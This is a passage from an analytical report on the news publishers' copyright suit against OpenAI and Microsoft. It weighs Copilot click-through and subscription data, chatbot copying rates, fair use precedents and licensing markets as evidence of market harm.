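A subscription rate about 2.4 times as high wouldn't make up for a click-through rate 90% lower. If search brought a newspaper 100 visits, the assistant would bring 10, and those 10 would produce about a quarter as many subscriptions as the 100 from search. But Microsoft reports that visits from Copilot had a subscription rate 15 times that of visits from search. If that held for the newspapers in the lawsuit, 10 visits from Copilot would produce 50% more subscriptions than 100 from search.

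This is the most favorable figure for Copilot that Microsoft has published, but there is some reason to doubt it. It implies that about 8% of visits from Copilot led to a subscription or a click on a subscribe button. Copilot supplied only part of the less than 1% of traffic that came from AI, so the rate may be based on few visits or on a handful of unusual sites. Microsoft doesn't give the number of visits.

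People who click through after reading an answer are also likely to be the most interested readers. If AI answers satisfied casual readers and only the keen ones clicked, the subscription rate would rise even though the newspaper had gained no subscribers. And a higher rate does little for sites that depend on advertising, such as many of Ziff Davis's, because they need many visits.

### The webinar slide

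The Microsoft slide mentioned earlier comes from James Murray's webinar in late May 2026, which covered what the company calls the human, LLM (large language model) and agentic web. People look for information themselves on the human web, ask AI to help them choose on the LLM web, and have software act for them on the agentic web.

According to Search Engine Roundtable, the slide appeared about nine and a half minutes in and included the point, under "LLM Web", that AI "summarizes results, reducing clicks and website visits". Murray hardly discussed the line, but it drew attention because Google maintains that its own clicks are stable and that studies showing a decline are flawed.

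The slide is consistent with the experiments on the direction of the effect, but it adds little evidence of its own, because Murray was describing a change that marketers should prepare for and may have drawn on the same public research as everyone else. Microsoft Advertising's *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026), which promoted Microsoft's tools for site owners about three weeks later, makes the related concession that businesses that let AI systems in get "little measurement and attribution" in return.

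### What Bing shows site owners

According to Search Engine Land, Microsoft promised site owners data on how their sites performed in AI answers as early as February 2023, but then combined it with web search data. Microsoft released a separate report, AI Performance, in public preview in Bing Webmaster Tools on February 10, 2026.

Like the test version described earlier, the report counts citations and has no click data. Microsoft Bing's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* explains that the totals combine citations from Copilot, AI summaries in Bing and some partners' products, and that they don't show where in an answer a citation appeared. The report shows only a sample of the grounding queries, which are the phrases the AI used to find the cited pages.

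Microsoft has since added more ways to analyze citations. Microsoft Bing's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* introduces Citation Share, the percentage of all citations for a grounding query that go to one site. If answers to a query contain 200 citations and 50 go to one newspaper, its share is 25%, even if nobody clicked any of them. Microsoft states that the measure isn't a share of traffic. The same update grouped queries into broad themes. In October 2026 Microsoft added estimates of how many citations each theme attracts across all sites, but Schwartz (2026), in *Topics Portfolio In Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Reports*, noted that there was still no click data.

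A citation count is a poor guide to visits without a click-through rate (CTR). *Inside Bing's New AI Performance Report* (Scott, 2026) gives data for a marketing agency's own site, which received 19,717 citations in 91 days, 69% of them for a single page. Those citations would have brought about 100 visits at a CTR of 0.5% and almost 1,000 at 5%.

Site owners can get the number of visits from Clarity, which has reported referrals from Copilot separately from those of other assistants since August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft Clarity beta cuts AI citation query sorting into ranked topics*. But the rough CTR described earlier, visits from Copilot divided by Bing's citations, is too low because the citations also include Bing summaries and partner products. If a site has 10,000 citations, 4,000 of them in Copilot, and 40 visits from Copilot, the calculation gives a CTR of 0.4% when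 the true one is 1%. Compared with a search CTR of 5%, Copilot's CTR would appear to be 92% lower instead of 80% lower.

The visit count can be wrong too. Southern (2026), in *Rank Tracker Data, ChatGPT Tags & AI Search Links*, reported in October that some ChatGPT links had lost the tags that identify where a visitor came from. A site that relies on these tags could record a drop in AI referrals even if the number of visitors from AI tools hasn't changed.

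Microsoft could remove most of these problems by adding a column for clicks, as Google has for its own AI features.

### Semrush stops tracking Copilot

Semrush, a marketing software company, sells a service that asks chatbots thousands of questions and records which brands and sites appear in the answers. It stopped tracking Copilot in its product for large companies on November 9, 2026. In a notice to customers, Semrush attributed the decision to changes in Copilot's "access requirements" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Semrush drops Copilot from AI visibility tracking on November 9*).

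Semrush didn't specify which changes it meant. Microsoft's terms of use have required people to sign in with a Microsoft account since August 18, 2026, which would make automated questioning harder. The notice describes the obstacle as affecting AI visibility platforms in general, so other companies may have to stop as well.

The service couldn't have tested the 94% figure, because it asked its own questions and had no record of what real users clicked. Its customers have, though, lost an independent check on which sites Copilot cites. Microsoft offers citation data to all Clarity users and argues that this data is better than rivals' simulations because it comes from actual queries. That is an advantage, but those customers now rely on Microsoft to report on its own product.

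### What outsiders can check

Site owners can learn more by combining their data. *What Bing's AI Actually Cites* (Dodge, 2026) analyzed 883,000 citations from 26 brands and found that support documents, PDFs and staff pages outranked blog posts. A group of newspapers could combine their citation data in the same way and add their counts of visits from Copilot. The resulting CTR would be too low for the reasons above, but if it came close to the CTR for ordinary search, that would be strong evidence that the gap has narrowed.

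A more accurate method would be a browser extension like the one in the randomized Google experiment. Volunteers could let it record every publisher link shown to them in Bing and Copilot, and every click. Researchers could then count shown links the same way for both products and compare similar questions, which nobody can do with the published figures. They would need many volunteers, because few people click on news links in a chat.

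Neither method can recover the CTRs from the months that Microsoft measured. The publishers' lawyers may be able to, because Microsoft gave them its internal comparison and, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), millions of Copilot conversations. Anyone else can check the 94% figure only if the court unseals the documents behind it.

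## How the click evidence bears on fair use and licensing

Judge Stein has to decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft's copying was fair use, and the click data matters in court only if it helps him do that. US copyright law gives judges four factors to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the defendant copied
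- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. Lawyers in AI cases argue mostly about the first and the fourth. A use does better on the first factor if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. News articles are largely factual, which helps the defendants on the second. On the third, the publishers object that the companies copied whole articles, while OpenAI replies that what counts is how much of an article the public gets to see.

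The click data bears mainly on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread", so they can look beyond the harm one company has caused so far. This helps the publishers, because few people find news through Copilot. It also makes the randomized Google experiment relevant, even though Google isn't a defendant, because the experiment measured how clicks change when AI answers appear on a large share of searches.

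The news publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft bear the burden of proof on market harm, according to PayAuthors. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Stein, put that burden on the defendant in a 2024 case about the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books. It also accepted that the book publishers were harmed, although they offered no empirical data of their own. That ruling weakens OpenAI's complaint that the news publishers' experts never produced a traffic study.

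### From a copied article to a lost visit

The publishers argue that AI companies copy articles to produce answers, that these answers replace visits to the publishers' sites, and that the lost visits count as harm to the market for the articles.

Grounded answers clearly depend on copying, because a chatbot needs fetched text to discuss the day's news. It is harder to show that copying one newspaper's article harmed that newspaper. Suppose five newspapers report a verdict and Copilot draws on all of them. Without the Times article, Copilot could have reported the verdict from the other four, and the reader still wouldn't have opened the Times. But if Microsoft had needed permission from all five, Copilot might have had no answer. The Supreme Court's "widespread" test favors considering all five together. This problem hardly arises for an exclusive investigation, because there is no other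 source.

The experiments support the claim that AI answers replace visits, but none tested Copilot, and OpenAI's economist found no effect of ChatGPT on visits to the publishers' sites. The gap in Microsoft's click-through rates probably also reflects differences in what people asked.

The CTRs also cover whole websites, while the fourth factor concerns only the articles in the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026), two thirds of the Times articles at issue appeared before 1981. A rate for all the newspaper's links, most of which presumably lead to recent stories, is almost no evidence of demand for an article from 1975. The mismatch is probably smaller for the articles that chatbots fetched for grounding, since people mostly ask about current events.

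The most difficult legal question for the publishers is whether a lost visit counts as market harm. Visits are worth money to a newspaper, but copyright protects the wording of an article, not the information in it, and many readers skip the visit because they already have the information.

### Facts and wording

OpenAI bases its defense on the principle that nobody owns facts. One of its examples is Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic. ChatGPT can report the appointment in different words even if the information came from the Times. If a user then doesn't open the Times article, the newspaper loses a visit, but on OpenAI's theory the loss comes from a fact the newspaper never owned.

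OpenAI says Stein has already rejected a claim that its models infringe articles by summarizing the facts in them. In October 2025 he let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their novels, but the plots of novels are invented, unlike the events in news articles.

OpenAI also cites a 1918 Supreme Court case between the Associated Press and a rival news agency, in which the Court said that copyright doesn't cover the facts in a news report. The AP still won, because the Court ruled that the rival's use of the AP's fresh news was unfair competition. US law has therefore sometimes protected the investment in gathering news, though not through copyright.

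Click data can't show whether a reader skipped an article because Copilot supplied its facts or because Copilot reproduced its wording. Microsoft's logs would record a link shown and not clicked whether Copilot gave the reader a date or three paragraphs of the reporter's prose. On OpenAI's theory, only the reproduced prose could cause market harm.

### How often chatbots repeat articles

Experts for both sides searched chat logs for copied text. An expert hired by the publishers found matches with news content, and Microsoft cites these matches as evidence that copying is rare. The Copilot numbers below come from Abu-Fadel's account of Microsoft's filings.

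| Conversations searched | What counted as a match | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 million Copilot conversations that mention the publishers' websites | At least 16 words in common with news content used for grounding | 59,545 | 0.73% |
| The same 8.2 million | At least 30 words matching a book in the authors' lawsuits | 24 | 0.0003% |
| A sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Verbatim copying from the news articles in the lawsuit | 24 | 0.00012% |

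It is a coincidence that both figures are 24. The share for news in Copilot is about 6,000 times the share for ChatGPT, but this doesn't mean Copilot is 6,000 times as likely to copy, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with news, while the Copilot conversations were included because they mention the publishers' sites. The Copilot count also includes matches with any news content used for grounding, and a match could be as short as 16 words.

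Sixteen matching words is a low threshold, since a quotation from a senator's speech can easily be that long and the newspaper doesn't own the senator's words. But a close paraphrase of a whole article could infringe without containing a run of 16 matching words. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting found 51 instances that Microsoft itself described as "substantial overlap" with the publisher's reporting. The Chicago Tribune screenshot described earlier shows that Copilot has also copied a whole article.

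Copying at this rate can't explain the click gap. If links in Bing search had a CTR of 5%, and people clicked at that same rate in chat except after answers containing a 16-word match, when nobody clicked at all, the CTR in chat would still be 4.96%. That is less than 1% lower than in search, while Microsoft's data for newspapers shows a CTR 83% to 93% lower. The conversations and the click counts may come from different periods, but that couldn't plausibly account for such a large difference. If only copied wording counts as harm, nearly all of the click gap is irrelevant.

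OpenAI's evidence on copying is even more favorable to the defense. The publishers' experts searched ChatGPT logs too, and OpenAI puts the rate of copying they found between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest verbatim passage anyone found was 43 words. OpenAI's expert also entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 replies.

The publishers' experts then tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using over 250 million prompts and some models that the public can't use. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. Such tests can show that a model has memorized text, but they are of little use for measuring lost visits, because people looking for news don't prompt models this way.

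### Training and grounding

The companies copied articles mainly to train models and to ground answers, and the click data bears much more directly on grounding.

The publishers' summary judgment motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). They are therefore using clicks in a grounded product as evidence of harm from training. OpenAI accuses them of confusing grounding with training, and it has a point. The publishers say the defendants' experts admitted that the models didn't need news articles to generalize to text they hadn't seen before. This helps the publishers argue that there was no good reason to copy the articles. But it also suggests that a model trained without their articles could have summarized the news just as well and reduced their clicks just as much.

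The connection is much closer for grounding. The article supplies the content of the answer, often within hours of publication, and the answer appears beside a link to the article that the reader may not click. The publishers argue that this use has the same purpose as the original, to deliver news to readers. The click data could therefore help them on the first factor as well as the fourth, because people who read an answer instead of an article presumably use it for the same purpose. OpenAI instead describes ChatGPT's browsing feature as a research tool that extracts facts from several pages and writes something new.

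OpenAI's motion asks for a ruling on both uses. Stein could decide that training was fair use and still send the claims about grounding to trial.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has asked the judge to make that distinction. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its filing, which supports neither side, accepts that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Under this approach, chatbots that fetch pages would have to obey the pages' licenses. Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse its text for free, provided they credit it and share any adapted version on the same terms. Wikimedia therefore isn't asking for fees, which makes its position more credible than that of a company hoping to sell content. But it still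 has an interest in visits, because Wikipedia finds its volunteer editors and donors among its readers.

*The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026) reports the foundation's warning that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web. The foundation objects to reproducing pages, but most AI answers restate them, so its proposal would leave the status of many answers unclear. A grounded answer that credits a newspaper and uses its own wording might satisfy Wikimedia, but the newspaper could still lose the visit.

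### What earlier cases say about market harm

OpenAI's main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, usually called Google Books. Google scanned millions of copyrighted books without permission to create a searchable database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Faces Copyright Reckoning in Authors' Generative AI Case*. Users could see only snippets a few lines long. The Second Circuit ruled in 2015 that this was fair use.

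The court accepted that authors could lose some sales because of snippets. Its example was a student who needs to know what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. But it held that such a loss generally doesn't count, because the student wanted a fact that the author doesn't own. It also required a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market, and losing some sales isn't enough to show one.

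Applied strictly to news, that reasoning would excuse almost any AI answer that doesn't copy wording, since most people read the news for facts. Stein could still distinguish Google Books because an AI answer is supposed to give readers what they need every time. Google's software cut snippets from pages without regard to what the reader needed, so a snippet would only occasionally be enough. The Second Circuit said that Google Books tested the boundaries of fair use, and Google offered much less than Copilot does.

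In an older case, Stein's court treated a low click-through rate as evidence against fair use. Meltwater, a news monitoring service, sent paying customers excerpts from Associated Press stories and argued that it worked like a search engine. Judge Denise Cote ruled against it in 2013, noting that its customers clicked through to the stories well under 1% of the time. She concluded that the service was replacing news sites instead of sending readers to them.

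The publishers can't rely too heavily on *Meltwater*. The decision doesn't bind Judge Stein, it came before *Google Books*, and the company Meltwater copied headlines and sentences word for word. OpenAI discusses the case only in a footnote on a different issue, whether a site that doesn't block crawlers has agreed to copying. But *Meltwater* shows why click-through rates can matter to a judge even when nobody has calculated the total number of lost visits.

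The two rulings on AI training that OpenAI cites came from federal judges in California in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on authors' books. He thought AI training could often fail the fourth factor because of market dilution, in which a model produces so many competing works that the originals sell less, even if none of the new works copies them. But the plaintiffs had presented hardly any evidence of dilution. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that he compared it to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

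The difference from Google Books matters to the publishers because, under Chhabria's approach, an AI product's output can cause market harm without copying a single sentence. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the Times says the plaintiffs in both California cases didn't show that AI outputs competed with their products. The click data is part of the Times' attempt to show such competition in its own case. But Chhabria was discussing books that a trained model might write, while Microsoft measured how often people clicked on links in grounded answers. The publishers would need Stein to extend the theory and to find that Google Books doesn't rule it out.

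In a third AI case, by contrast, a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal material to build a competing research tool. The tool didn't generate text. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI now argues that the appeals court's later ruling in the case doesn't apply to OpenAI's own training, so the ruling presumably went at least partly against Ross.

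### Licensing as a second kind of harm

A publisher can lose license fees even if it loses no visits. The Second Circuit counts lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Without that limit, counting lost fees would be circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee it could have charged. Judges Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count lost fees from licensing works for AI training.

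AI companies now pay for a lot of news, which suggests that a real licensing market exists. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp. Its 2023 agreement with Axel Springer covered summaries of the company's journalism in ChatGPT, with links, which is very close to the use the publishers are suing over. According to Abu-Fadel, Microsoft has launched a marketplace that brokers licensing deals between publishers and AI companies. That would make it harder for Microsoft to argue that no such market is likely to develop.

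The unsealed filings also describe Microsoft and OpenAI pricing content and exchanging it with each other. Abu-Fadel, citing the trade publication Digiday, quotes David Buttle, the founder of a publisher licensing coalition, as saying this "establishes that the content has a market price". That overstates the evidence, because if Microsoft charged OpenAI for a copy of the Bing index, the price could mostly reflect the cost of crawling and organizing billions of pages, and little of it the value of any newspaper's articles.

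Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that a license bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit doesn't establish a broader market, and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that robust markets for AI training licenses exist.

Sag's point about scale is much stronger for training than for grounding. A training set can include billions of pages from millions of owners, and nobody could find and pay most of them. A grounded answer uses a few pages, which the system has to identify to cite them. Microsoft already counts citations for site owners, so it could pay them for each citation.

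Click data could help set the price of a license. In the earlier example, a newspaper got 5 visits from 1,000 chat queries instead of the 18.6 it would have had from the searches they displaced. If a visit brings in 5 cents of advertising revenue, the newspaper loses 68 cents per 1,000 queries. It would want at least that much for a license, and more if the lost visits would have produced subscriptions. Microsoft might pay more or less than that, depending on how much worse Copilot's answers would be without the newspaper.

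### What Microsoft says

Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered the click figures directly in public. In its motion against the news publishers, filed before the percentages became public, Microsoft says there is "no evidence of market substitution for their works" and that the publishers have "every ability to opt out of web grounding". MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the passage.

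Taken literally, the first statement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's survey, in which more than a third of Copilot respondents would otherwise have used web search. Microsoft could mean that Copilot replaces searches but not articles, or that it replaces only the facts in articles. In its brief against the book authors, which it asks the court to read first, Microsoft (2026) argues that a use matters under copyright law only if it substitutes in a market that the plaintiff has an exclusive right to exploit. On that view, Microsoft could accept every percentage in the publishers' brief and still deny that the figures show any market harm.

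The opt-out is a weaker response. As with Google's opt-out, if other newspapers stayed in, a newspaper that left Copilot's answers would probably lose the clicks from its citations without regaining the readers who are satisfied with the answers alone. The publishers also say that copyright isn't an "opt out" system, and that they objected in their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing.

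OpenAI also argues that publishers gave it an implied license if they knew about its browsing agent and didn't block it. If Stein agrees, the copies OpenAI made through that feature before a publisher blocked it wouldn't infringe, regardless of how many clicks the publisher lost. That could remove part of the case without a ruling on harm.

### The government, outside briefs and other lawyers

The US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI on September 3, 2026. According to Axios, the department argues that the public benefit of training language models offsets any competitive harm to publishers. This argument doesn't depend on the harm being small, so the click data wouldn't refute it. The statement doesn't bind Stein, and its argument about training doesn't settle whether grounding is fair use.

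The government hasn't been consistent on the subject. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a law firm alert, contrasts the statement with a more cautious analysis by the US Copyright Office. In a 2025 pre-publication report, the Office considered grounding less likely to be transformative when the output summarizes retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it provides links. Bing Chat and Bing search differ in a similar way.

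*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. Among trade groups, the News/Media Alliance supports the publishers, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association supports the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft. Librarians and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also support the defendants. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined briefs for the plaintiffs.

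OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that it presented as support for fair use, including Sag's brief. Hendrix lists Sag as supporting neither party. The brief calls training highly transformative, but it also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in some circumstances. This could help the publishers if it covers answers that replace an article's expression without repeating it, though it wouldn't help them with readers who only wanted a fact.

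Lawyers also disagree about the unsealed material as a whole. The head of ChatGPT described its products as substitutive, which Alan Chapell, who runs a privacy and technology consulting firm, thinks "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer told Digiday that the documents are damaging but not decisive, since courts have treated some AI training as transformative. The second view seems more realistic. Calling the products substitutive doesn't settle whether ChatGPT replaces protected wording or unprotected facts, a distinction that could decide the fourth fair use factor under Google Books.

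### Where the case stands

Stein set a November 6 deadline for the last summary judgment replies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on November 24 that briefing in the book authors' cases was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing before deciding. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a fair use ruling in either set of cases.

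The evidence on harm has changed slightly since September. OpenAI says it found that plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed funding a key study they cited, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after an October 6 order. OpenAI can't object to the click figures on that ground, because Microsoft produced them for its own use.

The publishers could collect damages without proving how many visits they lost, because US law allows statutory damages without proof of financial loss. These are normally at least $750 for each infringed work. PPC Land reports that the publishers count 10.8 million articles, which would make the minimum about $8.1 billion if every article qualified. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of them and argues against counting each article separately.

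The click data may matter most to whether there is a trial. Microsoft's figures and Goldfarb's finding of no impact support different conclusions, which looks like the kind of factual dispute that rules out summary judgment and goes to a jury. But if Stein decides that visits lost because AI answers supplied facts can't count under the fourth factor, the dispute isn't material, and he could rule for the defendants on that factor without resolving it.
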